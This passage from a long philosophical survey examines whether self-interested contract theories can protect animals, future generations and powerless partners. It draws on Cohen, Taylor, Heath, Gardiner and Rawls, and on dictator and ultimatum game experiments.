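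Carruthers calls the belief that animals matter in themselves an illusion, which disappears when we ask what justifies our attitudes. Boonin-Vail replies that the belief that Clara matters in herself would disappear in the same way, since the only justification for either belief is that it benefits rational agents. This is a strong objection to giving Clara one kind of standing and a dog another. But it doesn't show that the two must receive equal protection, because the parties might still have reason to adopt much stricter rules about humans.

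Boonin-Vail argues that the rules about animals would be stricter than Carruthers allows. A party behind the veil of ignorance does not know whether she will be someone who slightly prefers meat sauce to tomato sauce or someone who cannot stop thinking about how farmers produced the meat. She would rather risk the small loss than the great distress, so she would condemn factory farming even though it happens out of sight. Boonin-Vail denies that the same reasoning would condemn private homosexual acts, since a ban would hurt gay people far more than it would comfort disapproving neighbours. Carruthers defends farm workers by arguing that earning a living is not a trivial motive, but Boonin-Vail points out that this does not excuse their customers, who pay for the suffering to get tastier food.

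His argument depends on the veil of ignorance, however, and Gauthier's bargainers know their own tastes. Animals can gain from such an agreement only if some bargainers insist on protecting them, or if the animals themselves can withhold something that people want.

### Protection from people who care

Cohen's idea of secondary moral standing depends on people insisting that others accept duties, as Bob did when he made Jane accept duties toward his dog. Robert Garner explains in *Much Ado About Nothing?* (2012) that Cohen reserves primary standing for those who can make agreements, so infants, like animals, can have only secondary standing. Christopher Morris similarly argues that no normal person would cooperate with someone who denied her children genuine moral standing.

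Bob could ask for less by treating the dog as his property and demanding compensation if Jane injured it. With secondary standing, Jane owes the duty to the dog itself. Carruthers's remarks about elderly relatives suggest why Bob might care about the difference. A man might think his neighbour may damage his car as long as the neighbour pays for it, but he does not think the same about injuring his grandmother.

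Whether the others accept such a demand depends on how many people make it and how much agreeing would cost. Suppose 100 villagers each gain 0.5 units a month from dealing with each of their neighbours, and a ban on cruel chicken farming would add 4 units a month to every meat-eater's food bill. If five villagers refuse to deal with anyone who opposes the ban, each opponent loses 2.5 units a month, which is less than the ban would cost him. If ten refuse, each opponent loses 5 units and does better to accept the ban. But the threat has to be believable, and each of the ten would lose 45 units a month by carrying it out if the other 90 villagers held out.

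Bob's dog is much easier to protect, because Jane gives up almost nothing by leaving it alone. Cohen (2008), in *Contractarianism and Interspecies Welfare Conflicts*, expects the parties to favour humans when human and animal welfare conflict. He also describes how people might protect the Gila monster, a lizard, without giving it any standing. Its saliva yields compounds that help to treat diabetes, so people might forbid anyone to destroy these lizards pointlessly, even if torturing one would wrong only other humans. In his later article on inequality of moral standing, Cohen argues that a contract can give some beings more standing than others without permitting the oppression that egalitarians fear.

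The philosopher Julia Tanner objects that secondary standing is counterintuitive and fragile, even if people owe the resulting duties directly to animals. The protection depends on human affection, so it misses animals that nobody loves and disappears if people stop caring. As Garner reports, Cohen concedes that the result depends on "how many people insist on direct moral regard, and for which animals". Brian Barry observed that people tend to sympathize with companion animals, not with those they eat or use in experiments. Even two puppies from the same litter could have different standing because somebody has adopted only one.

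Cohen also accepts that his theory would permit people to torture horses if nobody thought it wrong, though he adds that doing so would still be wrong and would wrong the horses. This admission is damaging because it means the agreement does not explain why the horses have a claim, only why self-interested people might respect one.

Another worry is that people who love mountains could demand moral standing for mountains. Cohen replies that a mountain has no welfare, so nobody can owe it anything. Garner asks why, in that case, the capacity to suffer does not give animals moral standing without any agreement. A contractarian can answer that welfare determines which beings could be owed duties, while self-interest determines which of those duties people have reason to accept. That answer is consistent, but it leaves a hen unprotected if only a few villagers mind her suffering.

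### Can animals bargain for themselves?

Taylor (2014), in *Grounding Animal Rights in Mutual Advantage Contractarianism*, argues that some animals can earn rights without a human to insist on them. An animal qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. It can respond appropriately to the way others treat it.
2. It can impose costs on those who treat it badly, for instance by withholding a benefit.
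3. These costs outweigh what people gain by treating it without restraint.

A cat can meet all three conditions. A mistreated cat may hide and refuse to be stroked, so an owner who wants its affection will lose more than he gains. Mosquitoes fail the first condition. Taylor would happily stop killing them and give them other food if they stopped biting him, but they cannot keep such a deal. Ladybirds fail the third, because their bites don't stop his young nephew from picking them up. Bees may have met the third condition until people found ways to take honey without being stung.

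None of these conditions requires an animal to understand an agreement. Cohen sees little convincing evidence that animals can agree to mutual restraint, but Taylor requires only that animals change their behaviour when people change theirs. Taylor's requirement also casts doubt on Gauthier's remark that people benefit from horses without cooperating with them. Taylor mentions anecdotal evidence that working horses have gone on strike over their conditions. If force does not make a horse work reliably, its owner has a reason to offer it better terms.

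Dogs get the most protection on this account. They can withhold company and service, and a starved or abused dog may attack people who had nothing to do with its treatment, including children. Taylor concludes that dogs generally have rights to food, shelter and health care, and rights against abuse. But these rights depend on what people want from the dog. If beating a guard dog made it guard better, the added security would count against giving it anything beyond what it needed to stay strong. Dogs used in medical experiments have no rights if the experiments' benefits exceed their costs, since researchers can confine the dogs and so have little to fear from them.

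Taylor also gives cows rights to adequate food, health care and protection from predators, because cows produce little milk or meat without these. He admits that cows cannot deliberately withhold milk or meat, which makes his conclusion hard to reconcile with his own conditions. A tomato plant also yields less if nobody waters it, but no one thinks the gardener owes it water. A farmer has a selfish reason to feed his cow, but the cow has not given him that reason by responding to his conduct.

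Even if we call such protections rights, they extend only as far as the farmer profits from them. Suppose he can keep 1,000 chickens in reasonable comfort or crowd 1,300 into the same shed. If crowding kills 5 per cent of them, he still has 1,235 to sell. As long as the extra 235 birds bring in more than the additional feed costs, he earns more by crowding them, even though they suffer. Taylor accepts that animals have no right to life if people want to eat them, and that a farmer may stop feeding his cows in a famine. He also notes an odd consequence of his view. If everyone gave up meat and milk, cows would lose the rights they now have, because people would no longer want anything from them.

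Squirrels and bears have no direct rights on Taylor's account. Bears are dangerous, but leaving them alone does not remove the danger. For animals like these he proposes "protectorate status", which resembles secondary standing except that people owe the duties to the humans who care about the animal rather than to the animal itself. He thinks most North Americans are disgusted by pointless cruelty, so a general ban on it could benefit them all.

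Demands of this kind could become oppressive if, for example, a majority that disapproved of homosexuality threatened gay people until they gave in. Taylor answers that everyone belongs to some minority and so has a reason to limit such threats. He therefore relies only on strong preferences that nearly everyone shares. This limit makes protectorate status less dangerous to human minorities, but it also reduces the protection chickens get, because most people accept harm to farm animals that brings some benefit.

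### Hiding species, or appointing trustees

Tom Regan, a leading defender of animal rights, argued that if Rawls's veil of ignorance hides a person's class and talents, it could also hide her species. A party who might turn out to be a broiler chicken would not agree to crowded sheds. In *Animal Rights*, Mark Rowlands also defends animals using a revised version of Rawls's original position. Garner quotes him as calling contractarianism, properly understood, the "greatest ally" of animal rights.

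Carruthers replies that this change would make the theory incoherent. In his view, people construct morality so that they can live together and justify themselves to one another, which explains why they care about it. The theory would lose this explanation if the parties had to ignore that they were rational agents. The reply works for a theory that aims to explain morality by what it does for rational agents. But the two sides disagree partly about whether that is morality's only purpose, and the philosopher Norcross accuses all the well-known contract theories of begging the question against animals.

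Bauer and Svolba, in *Justice at the Margins*, try to include Clara without including animals. They think the parties behind the veil would protect everyone in whom they could recognise themselves. A pharaoh can think that he might have been a slave if he had been born into another family. Similarly, an able person can think that she might have been born with Clara's disability, but she cannot recognise herself in a cat. However, some philosophers hold that nobody could have had different parents, and on that view the pharaoh could not have been that slave. If merely imagining himself as the slave is enough to protect the slave, Bauer and Svolba have to explain why imagining oneself as a cat is not enough to protect the cat.

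Another way to include animals is to let trustees speak for them. Garner reports that Scanlon considered this for any being that has a good of its own, if that good is similar enough to ours to compare and there is something it is like to be that being. Scanlon thought that a being that can feel pain probably meets these conditions, but he was unsure whether meeting them was enough to include it in the contract.

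Carruthers objects that trees also have a good, so somebody would have to represent them too. But Scanlon's conditions exclude trees, since there is nothing it is like to be a tree. Carruthers's better objection is that the proposal is circular. People would appoint a trustee for chickens only if they already believed that chickens mattered morally, but the contract was supposed to explain which beings matter.

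For the same reason, neither proposal can be part of mutual-advantage contractarianism. A farmer gains nothing by pretending not to know his own species, or by negotiating with a trustee whose client has nothing to offer him. Scanlon's parties might accept the trustee because, according to the advocacy group Animal Ethics, they act from basic respect for others as well as from self-interest.

Respect among humans is not enough to protect animals. Barry adopted Scanlon's kind of contract, in which each person can veto a proposed principle, but he did not include trustees to represent animals. Garner concludes that meat producers and drug companies could then veto almost any animal protection rule that went further than banning gratuitous cruelty. A democratic majority could still pass such a rule as ordinary law. The British Parliament banned hunting with hounds in 2004, for example, but a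 later parliament could repeal the ban without violating Barry's principles of justice.

### Nussbaum's alternative

Martha Nussbaum bases animals' claims on her view that justice is about what each individual is able to do and be, not on a contract. In *Justice for Animals* (2023), she argues that sentient animals strive to live the life characteristic of their species, and that people do them an injustice by wrongfully thwarting this striving. On this view, a hen that cannot spread her wings has a complaint of her own, whether or not any human is upset about it.

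Nussbaum also thinks that animals have only a weak form of moral entitlement if they can enter a contract only through trustees. Cohen takes the complaint to be that trustees filter the animals' interests through their own. He replies that this is a fault of careless trustees, not of trusteeship, since a good trustee would consider only the animal's good. He seems right about how trustees should behave, but his reply gives no reason for a self-interested person to let them take part.

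A contractarian can raise the same question against Nussbaum, since her theory gives a selfish farmer no more reason to act than it gave Gauthier's sceptic. Taylor admits that his theory gives animals less than most of their advocates want, but suggests that it may provide a stronger and more persuasive foundation for the rights it does support. This is an advantage for a pet dog, because even a selfish owner has some reason to treat the dog well, but a selfish farmer can be persuaded to give the chicken little beyond what he would have provided anyway.

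If Nussbaum convinced nearly everyone, the contract could protect hens as well, because people would insist on it. Garner sees some value in this feature of contract theories, since it reflects how animals' interests enter politics in practice. But people would care because of Nussbaum's argument, and the contract would only turn their concern into a rule.

### A dog, a chicken and a fish

The proposals differ most in what they offer the chicken:

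| Source of protection | Pet dog | Broiler chicken | Wild fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary moral standing | Strong protection, because owners insist on it and it costs others little | Little, unless many people insist and will pay more for meat | Hardly any, unless people come to care about fish |
| Direct mutual advantage | Food, shelter, health care and freedom from abuse, if people want its willing company or service | Enough food and care to grow into good meat, but no right to life | None |
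| A veil that hides species | Equal consideration with humans | Equal consideration, which would rule out factory farming | Equal consideration, if it is sentient |
| Trustees | A direct hearing for its interests | A direct hearing, with a result that depends on how its pain compares with human gains | A direct hearing, if it can feel pain |
| Nussbaum's theory | A chance to live a dog's characteristic life | A chance to live a chicken's characteristic life | A chance to live a fish's characteristic life, if it is sentient |

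Self-interest can still give people a reason to limit what they do to wild fish. Taylor argues that nearly everyone wants to preserve the ecosystems that human life depends on, and that this could justify strong protection for the wild animals those ecosystems need. Suppose a lake replaces 200 fish a year and the villages around it have been catching 300. The villages would all gain in the long run by agreeing to catch no more than 200. The agreement would save the stock, but it would not limit how painfully the villagers killed those 200 fish.

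## Can the living owe anything to people not yet born?

The villagers who limit their catch to 200 fish a year do so for their own sake, though the limit also leaves a stocked lake to the people who will live there in two centuries. If the villagers found a cheaper way of fishing that would empty the lake only after they were all dead, their agreement would give them no reason to avoid it. Although Gauthier excluded the unborn, he thought self-interest gives the living a reason to save for their successors, because each generation shares part of its life with the next.

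### Power that runs one way

Power among contemporaries can shift, as when a poor region grows rich or a sick man recovers. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that the imbalance of power between living people and those of the remote future is permanent. We can use up their resources and even shape what they will want, while someone born in 2200 can do nothing to a person who died in 2090. She might decide whether to honour the dead person's last wishes, but this gives her power only over people who care what happens after they die.

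Our choices also affect who will exist. The European Commission estimated in 2014 that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births, and most of these children would probably not exist without it. An energy policy can have the same effect, because it changes where people work and whom they meet. Suppose a country burns all its cheap fuel, and a woman born there 150 years later has a hard life that is still worth living. If the country had conserved its fuel, her ancestors would have met other partners and she would never have been born. So the policy has not made her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

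This is awkward for a theory that measures each person's gain against a baseline of what they would have had without an agreement, because without the agreement this woman might not have existed. Gauthier's proviso has the same difficulty. Applying it requires judging whether she would have fared better in our absence, but she would not have existed without us.

Some philosophers instead compare a future person's life with a decent minimum and say that the policy wrongs her if it leaves her below that minimum. On their view, it is enough that she will have interests when she exists and that we can damage them now. This may well be the right account of her claim, but it gives a self-interested person no reason to respect that claim.

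### Gauthier's chain of generations

In *Morals by Agreement* (p. 299), Gauthier points out that generations "do not march on and off the stage of life in a body". Each person deals with people older and younger than herself. When she settles terms with her elders, she has to consider the terms she will need from her juniors, who will need terms with people younger still. Gauthier concludes that cooperation links people who never meet.

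Arrhenius (1999) illustrates the idea with a family in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*. A mother wants her daughter to look after her in old age. The daughter expects a relative who is not yet born to look after her in turn, but he will do so only if he has £10,000 in the bank. If the mother leaves him nothing, the daughter will save for her own old age instead of spending money on her mother. If buying care would cost the mother more than £10,000, she does better to leave him the money. He can in a sense punish her for spending it, even if she dies before he is born.

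Kevin Sauvé objected in 1995 that such a chain could never start. Gauthier's constrained maximizers cooperate only with others who cooperate, so if each generation will save only when earlier ones have, none will ever save. Joseph Heath replied in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997) that people don't need this disposition if they treat dealings between generations as a repeated game.

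A simple model shows how such a game works. Each person lives for two periods. When she is young, she can pay 1 unit to support an old person, who gains 3 because he can no longer work. Anyone who refuses when young gets no support when old, although refusing to help a cheat does not count as cheating. Let *d* be the weight that a young person gives to gains in old age, which is below 1 if she is impatient or might die early. Paying is then worth 3*d* − 1 to her, while refusing is worth 0, so the practice holds if:

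3*d* > 1

If she gives old age half the weight of the present, she gains 0.5 by paying. If she gives it only 0.3, she loses 0.1 and will refuse. As in Sugden's collection for sick workers, the punishment is believable because the others lose nothing by imposing it.

The people who support her in old age had not been born when she paid. So people not yet born have something to offer the living, provided the living expect them to exist and be able to pay. This is another form of indirect reciprocity, since she never has to repay the person who benefited her.

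In a 2013 article, Heath used pay-as-you-go pensions, in which today's workers pay for today's pensions, as a real example of cooperation between generations. Heath (2025) revisits this work in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation* and finds the same cooperation in private saving. A retired woman may think she is living on her own money, but younger people have to produce her food and accept her money for it. If she invested her savings in machines instead of hoarding goods, those workers can also produce more. Heath says that people in rich countries can therefore give up about a fifth of their earnings and expect to live for some eighteen years without working. Their own retirement gives them a reason to leave productive equipment to their successors.

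The arrangement is vulnerable if people expect their successors to refuse. In 1997, Heath described Canadian baby boomers who wanted to leave the Canada Pension Plan because they had contributed so little that they expected younger workers to refuse to pay for their support. Falling birth rates create a similar problem. *Intergenerational Cooperation and Justice between Age Groups* (Bognár 2024) examines how indirect reciprocity can break down under real demographic trends. If each generation in the simple model were half the size of the one before, each old person would gain only 1.5, so the practice would hold only if *d* were above two thirds.

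### Waste that outlives everyone

Now suppose each young person also produces a drum of waste. She can give up 1 unit to make it safe, or bury it and give up nothing. A buried drum leaks after everyone now living has died, and somebody then loses 10 units.

Burying the drum saves her 1 unit and harms nobody she will ever meet. The people who will decide whether to support her in old age will also be dead before it leaks, so they have no complaint against her. The leak doesn't end the practice of supporting the old either. The victim loses 10 units whether or not she supports the old, so supporting them is still worth 3*d* − 1 to her, and she keeps the practice going.

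A defender of Gauthier could reply that people might adopt a stricter rule, which also denies support to anyone who buries waste. A young person gives up 2 units by obeying this rule, so it can last if 3*d* is greater than 2. With *d* at 0.8, she gains 0.4 by obeying it and nothing if she buries her waste and doesn't support the old. But everyone now alive would gain 1.4 under the ordinary rule, which lets them bury their drums. Like the workers' collection that includes members who can never pay, the stricter rule could last once it existed, but self-interested people would have no reason to introduce it.

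The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2003 that such cases are worse than a prisoner's dilemma. He called the basic version the "pure intergenerational problem" and stated it for generations that do not overlap. The drums show the difference. The table leaves out the support of the old:

| | Every generation buries its waste | Every generation makes it safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Generations before the first leak** | 0 | −1 |
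| **Each later generation** | −10 | −1 |

Unlike the two soldiers at the mountain pass, the earliest generations lose even if everyone cooperates, so they have nothing to gain from an agreement. Later generations would have wanted one, but by their turn they cannot change what their predecessors did, and each saves 1 by burying its own waste.

In *A Contract on Future Generations?* (2009), Gardiner finds the chains that Gauthier and Rawls propose between generations inadequate so far. He thinks contract theorists must either rethink their approach or devise a new contract specifically for relations between generations. In *Protecting future generations*, he calls the underlying problem "intergenerational buck-passing" and considers climate change a plausible example.

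The overlap between generations helps when some of the damage comes early. If a drum made today's children lose 2 of the 10 units within their own lifetimes, they would have a selfish reason to make its safe disposal a condition of supporting their elders, which would also benefit people in the distant future. This reply partly works for climate change, because people who are now young will live through some of the warming, but it fails for a container that stays sealed for three centuries.

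### Could a distant collapse threaten the living?

Heath's 1997 argument is more ambitious than the pension example, because he claims that every future generation has an effective threat against all earlier ones. Arrhenius explains it with a simplified model. People live for eighty years and one is born every twenty, so four are alive at any time, and they farm a cornfield together. Each worker receives 2 units for every person working, while a shirker receives 3 units more than each worker does. If nobody works, each person gets 3.

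The oldest person shirks, because nobody can punish her later. The other three work and receive 6 units each, while she receives 9. If anyone younger shirks, cooperation ends for good. Someone who works until her last period gets 27 units over her life, whereas someone who shirks in her first period gets 7 units then and 3 in each of the next three, for a total of 16.

The four people alive today now find a fertiliser that would raise the workers' harvest by half for one period but permanently destroy the soil after all four had died. Heath reasons backward from the disaster. In the last period before it, nobody has any future cooperation to lose, so everyone shirks. People in the period before that know this, so they also have nothing to lose by shirking, and so on back to the present. Anyone who used the fertiliser would therefore get 3 units now instead of the 6 or 9 she could have had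 without it. Heath adds that the non-identity problem does not arise for him, because he rules out the fertiliser by appealing to the interests of existing people, not to any duty to their descendants.

Arrhenius doubts that we should trust this kind of backward reasoning. It requires people to be extremely rational and to be sure that everyone else is too. It also leads to a well-known paradox. A professor announces a surprise examination next week. Her students reason that it cannot be on Friday, since by Friday morning they would expect it. They then rule out Thursday and each earlier day in the same way, and conclude that there can be no surprise examination, yet the professor can still surprise them with one.

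His other objections are more damaging because they apply even if the reasoning is sound. If the soil recovers after one barren period, people still have later harvests to lose, so cooperation survives. Arrhenius's payoffs imply that the three oldest users of the fertiliser then gain 3 units each and the youngest gains 1 over her life. The next four people to be born lose 5, 5, 5 and 3. The users gain 10 units in total and their successors lose 18, but nobody has a selfish reason to stop cooperating. People could use the fertiliser again each time the soil recovered.

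Arrhenius calculates that the damage can last for two generations if four generations are alive at once, and for six if eight are. If people live 80 years, the soil can stay barren for 40 years in the first case and 60 in the second. How much protection distant people receive therefore depends on how finely the theorist divides the population into generations.

Heath's argument also does not rule out permanent damage that leaves cooperation barely worthwhile. Suppose the fertiliser reduces what each person gets by cooperating to slightly more than the 3 units she would have without cooperation. Future people will still farm together, because a small gain is better than none. Or the living might deplete the rivers and forests as well, so that future people get 1 unit if they cooperate and 0 if they refuse. They would be desperately poor but would still gain by cooperating.

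Heath recognises that his threat does not rule out every bad policy. He suggests that future generations could also refuse to cooperate under policies they found unfair, and that a hypothetical bargain between generations could determine what counts as unfair. Arrhenius replies that refusing would be irrational, since they would lose by it. This is a little too quick, because someone who expects everybody else to shirk gets 3 by shirking and only 2 by working alone, so a general refusal can sustain itself. General acceptance can also sustain itself, however, and it is better both for the people with the fertiliser and for those who would have to carry out the refusal. Heath says that game theory leaves the theorist free "to make something up" at this point. Arrhenius is right that a fair bargain added in this way does not come from self-interest.

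Another reply is that people who do not yet exist already benefit the living, because the living expect them. Investors will pay workers to dig a tunnel today if they think travellers will still be paying tolls in sixty years. Samuel Scheffler similarly argues that people would lose confidence in the value of much of what they do if they knew that humanity would soon die out. The living therefore have good selfish reasons to want successors who are prosperous enough to continue these activities. But investors give little weight to remote losses. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a loss of a million units in 200 years has a present value of about 58 units, so a purely financial calculation would favour a policy that caused this loss if it gained more than 58 units today.

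### Rawls's two rules for saving

Rawls faced this problem too, although his parties do not bargain from strength. They know that they are contemporaries but not which generation they belong to. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the parties decide can change that. So if they care only about themselves, they will choose to save nothing for later generations.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls avoided this result by assuming that the parties care about their descendants, as heads of families do. They would then agree to pass on enough capital to maintain just institutions, and to conserve natural resources. Gentile and Sacconi's *Justice Across Generations* (2026) reports Brian Barry's objection that a principle of justice should not depend on natural parental feeling. Carruthers adds in *Contractualism on animals (1)* that not everyone has children, so a party might gamble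 on being childless.

The family assumption relies on affection, which Gauthier's bargainers must set aside. A contractarian could still use it by allowing people to insist on protection for those they love, much as Cohen does to give animals secondary moral standing. But parents who care about their grandchildren may care little about who is alive when a drum leaks in three hundred years. Donald Hubin's *Justice and Future Generations* proposes, as an alternative to Rawls's solution, that we have duties regarding future people but do not owe those duties to them. This avoids having to explain how someone who does not exist could acquire a claim on us. It also means a generation that squandered everything would not wrong its successors.

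Rawls later gave up the family assumption. In his revised version, each generation must follow the savings rule it would have wanted all earlier generations to follow. Suppose each generation can save 10 units and so provide the next with 20. If all save, every generation after the first gains 10, so people who did not know their place in the sequence would have a strong reason to want a rule of saving.

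The revised rule doesn't require parental love, but it does require people to follow the rule they would have liked others to follow. That is a commitment to fairness, which a theory of mutual advantage also cannot assume at the start. A self-interested generation that has already received its 20 units would do better by spending the other 10 on itself. David Heyd points out that later people could do nothing to correct this injustice. Gauthier therefore cannot use either of Rawls's solutions. The second is better for Rawls because it protects people whom nobody now alive loves and requires only the impartiality on which he bases the rest of his theory.

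### Newer accounts of reciprocity

Recent writers have tried to extend reciprocity across generations without relying on threats. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice*, by Matthias Fritsch, argues that people are indebted to earlier generations and meet that obligation by caring for later ones. Many people who inherit a house or a forest feel this way. But the dead cannot enforce the obligation, so someone who feels no gratitude has no selfish reason to meet it. It is also unclear what a generation would owe if its predecessors had left it nothing but damage, such as a poisoned lake.

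Anja Karnein treats earlier and later generations as contributors to a shared project that no single generation could complete. Reglitz, in *The Practice Independence of Intergenerational Justice*, is sceptical of basing justice on shared practices, because none connects us with people in the distant future. Heyd rejects reciprocity as a basis for justice between generations and appeals to solidarity with future people, which depends on whether we happen to identify with them.

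Gentile and Sacconi introduce a collection of new papers with different views of what reciprocity means. Axel Gosseries keeps the exchange of benefits, but only among people whose lives overlap. He argues that reciprocity between the young and the old is really between the same people at different stages of life, and that we should compare whole birth cohorts to allow for changes in their size. Elisabetta Galeotti thinks changes in cohort size make a fair exchange unworkable even among the living, and would instead guarantee everyone enough for each stage of life. Tiziana Andina regards past, present and future people as members of one political community, and thinks we should judge our decisions partly from the standpoint of members who cannot yet act.

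Christie Hartley, whose broad definition of cooperation might include Clara, offers the most promising way to base obligations to people we will never meet on reciprocity. She derives these obligations from what living citizens owe one another. Citizens are maintaining a society of free and equal people that they expect others to inherit, and they know their successors will have the same inviolable status as they do. If they ruin their successors' chances of continuing that society, they break their commitment to one another. This explains why burying the drums is wrong even if the person who will suffer from them can do nothing for us. But Hartley's argument relies on respect for persons as equals, and a villager who wants only a good catch and a secure old age has made no commitment to that.

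## How do people and language models treat powerless partners in experiments?

Few real villagers care only about their catch and their old age. Economists and psychologists have tested how selfish people are by asking them to divide money with partners who can do nothing in return.

Their results are evidence about whether mutual-advantage contractarianism explains the norms people follow, which is mainly how Vanderschraaf uses it. If people restrain themselves only because others could help or harm them, they should treat a partner worse as her power falls, and worst when she has none. The experiments cannot settle whether excluding the powerless is justified. Buchanan's view that robbing them is wrong does not depend on how many participants do it, and neither does the question Gauthier's sceptic could ask about what he would gain by sharing.

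### What is a veto worth?

The simplest test compares the ultimatum game, where the recipient can veto the offer, with the dictator game, where she can't. If fairness alone explained people's offers, they would give the same amount in both. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of hundreds of experiments with the two games, examines whether the result of this comparison depends on how economically developed a society is.

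People offer a substantial share when the recipient has a veto. In *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Güth and van Damme (1998) review earlier ultimatum experiments and report that the most common offer is exactly half and the average is more than 30 per cent. Fewer than 1 per cent of results come close to what purely selfish players would do.

People give less when the recipient cannot veto the split, but most still give something. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of 131 papers and found that dictators gave away about 28 per cent of the money on average, although more than a third gave nothing. An earlier survey by the economist Colin Camerer put the typical figure nearer 20 per cent. So the recipient's power affects how much they receive, as the theory predicts, but it does not explain why most dictators give anything to someone who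 cannot object.

A contractarian might reply that the dictators were protecting their reputations, since the experimenter could see what they did. The evidence partly supports this. Giving fell by about half when Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues kept even the experimenter from knowing who had given what. But the giving that remained is harder to explain by self-interest.

Generosity toward the powerless also depends on what choices dictators have. In some versions of the game, they can take money from the recipient as well as give it. Engel found no significant effect of this option, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed his data and found that it clearly reduces giving, while confirming his other results. When taking is allowed, keeping everything is no longer the meanest choice. Some dictators who give a little may therefore want to avoid the meanest choice rather than to help.

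Sympathy matters more when the recipient has no power. Charness and Gneezy (2008), whose experiment is summarised in the encyclopedia article *Ultimatum game*, told some players their partner's surname. Dictators who knew it gave significantly more, but ultimatum game offers did not rise in the same way, apparently because those players thought more about being rejected. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators see the recipients and hear something about them, average giving rose to 52 per cent. This is roughly what Hume's account of humanity would predict, including its weakness, since recipients whom nobody can see get much less.

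### A third player with no say

Güth and van Damme put a powerful and a powerless recipient into the same game. A proposer had to divide 120 points among herself, a responder and a third player, known as the dummy, with at least 5 points for each. The responder could reject the division, leaving all three with nothing, but the dummy had no say. The 216 participants were undergraduates at Tilburg University in the Netherlands.

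The experimenters also varied what the responder knew when she decided. When she could see the whole division, experienced proposers gave her about 40 points and the dummy about 10. When she could see only her own share, she still got about a third of the total, but the dummy's share fell to little more than the minimum. When she could see only the dummy's share, proposers gave her almost nothing and treated the dummy better, presumably to look generous.

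If the proposers had cared about fairness for its own sake, their offers should not have depended on which share the responder could see. Güth and van Damme conclude that the proposers had no intrinsic interest in a fair result, and that fairness works as a social norm only when someone can monitor it.

The responders also did little for the dummy. They rejected 39 of 540 proposals, and experienced responders never did so purely for the dummy's sake. This is only limited evidence against the idea that third parties will protect those who cannot protect themselves, because a rejection left both the responder and the dummy with nothing. If a proposal gave the proposer 70 points, the responder 40 and the dummy 10, a responder who rejected it would give up her own 40 points and also take away the dummy's 10. A responder who cared a great deal about the dummy would therefore have good reason to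 accept.

Later experiments mostly agree. A literature review in *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game* finds that dummy players usually receive comparatively little, and that adding one does not fundamentally change how the other two bargain. Goerg, Güth and colleagues (2008), in *Distributive fairness in an intercultural ultimatum game*, ran a three-player version with participants from different places, in which only the proposer knew how much there was to divide. They confirmed several earlier patterns but attributed them to concern for others as well as strategy.

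The results are not limited to students. Güth, Schmidt and Sutter (2007), in *Bargaining outside the lab*, recruited 5,132 readers of the German weekly *Die Zeit* for a three-person bargaining game and found that students in the laboratory behaved much like the readers. Older participants and women cared more about equal shares. Those who took part online were more selfish than those who replied by post or fax.

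### Is it worse to have a little power or none?

Most of these experiments compare a recipient who has a full veto with one who has none, but power comes in degrees. Suppose a selfish player has 100 units to divide and thinks that half of all recipients would reject an offer of 10, while everyone would accept 40. If rejection destroys everything, offering 10 brings her 45 units on average and offering 40 brings her 60, so she offers 40. If rejection destroys only a tenth of each player's share, offering 10 brings her 85.5 on average, so she prefers offering 10 to offering 40. If the recipient cannot reject, the player offers nothing.

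The mutual-advantage view predicts that offers will keep falling as the recipient grows weaker. *Less power or powerless?* (Handgraaf et al., 2008) tested this with a modified ultimatum game. Offers fell as the balance of power shifted toward the person making them, but rose again when recipients had no power at all.

The researchers attribute this rise to a change in how people saw the situation. People bargained with a weak partner as an opponent, but felt responsible for what happened to a partner who could do nothing. Recipients did not foresee this. They preferred more power to less and expected to do especially badly with none.

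This is awkward for the theory because its prediction fails in the case where it implies that nothing is owed. The result fits better with Sugden's reading of Hume, in which humane treatment has a motive of its own. It also suggests that the people worst placed may be those with only a little to bargain with. Eriksson's contributors who produce something, but less than they need, could be too weak to demand a living and too capable to make anyone feel responsible for them. This is speculation, since the experiment tested small changes in a game rather than decisions about who gets food.

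In another experiment, by contrast, hardly anyone was generous to a recipient who could not punish them. According to *Ultimatum game*, Bolton and Zwick (1995) found that about 30 per cent of outcomes in their standard game matched what selfish players would do. Hiding the players' choices from the experimenter raised this to 46 per cent, and removing the recipient's power to punish raised it to nearly 100 per cent.

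The two results may be compatible. Bolton and Zwick's recipients could turn down their own share, but the other player kept hers either way. If people feel responsible only for those who are plainly helpless, recipients with a useless veto may not prompt that feeling, and they can't punish a low offer either. Testing this would require running the two versions side by side.

People also differ in why they share. Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, found that mainly self-interested bargainers used fairness as a tactic. An average offer can therefore hide the difference between people who share regardless of what the recipient can do and people who share only when they have to. How well the powerless do depends on which kind of person they meet, and the contractarian explanation may be correct only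 for the second group.

### Do bystanders protect the recipient?

In Vanderschraaf's Provider-Recipient Game, people help the powerless because others would punish them for refusing. Fehr and Fischbacher tested whether bystanders do punish in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004). A dictator had 100 points and could give up to half of them to a recipient who had none. A third player with 50 points could then spend some to reduce the dictator's income, removing 3 points for each point spent. The players were anonymous and met only once, so a selfish bystander would never have spent any.

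About 60 per cent of the 22 bystanders were willing to punish a dictator who gave less than half. They had to decide in advance how to respond to each possible gift, which may have made them calmer than if they had seen a real one. A dictator who gave nothing could expect to lose 42 points.

The fines were slightly too small to make selfishness unprofitable. A dictator lost about 8.4 points in fines for every 10 she held back, so she ended up with about 58 points if she kept everything and 50 if she shared equally. Dictators gave 24.5 points on average, which is close to what people give when nobody is watching over them.

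A second experiment with 92 participants compared bystanders with recipients who could punish on their own behalf. Both had money to pay for it. The figures below are for a dictator who holds back 10 more points from an equal share:

| Who can punish | Dictator gains by keeping 10 points | Dictator loses in fines | Net result for the dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient | 10 | 13.6 | −3.6 |
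| A bystander | 10 | 6.2 | +3.8 |

A recipient who could punish could therefore make fair treatment more profitable than unfair treatment, but a single bystander's punishment was too small to do so. Two bystanders who each punished this much would be enough, because their fines would total 12.4 points, but each might leave the punishing to the other.

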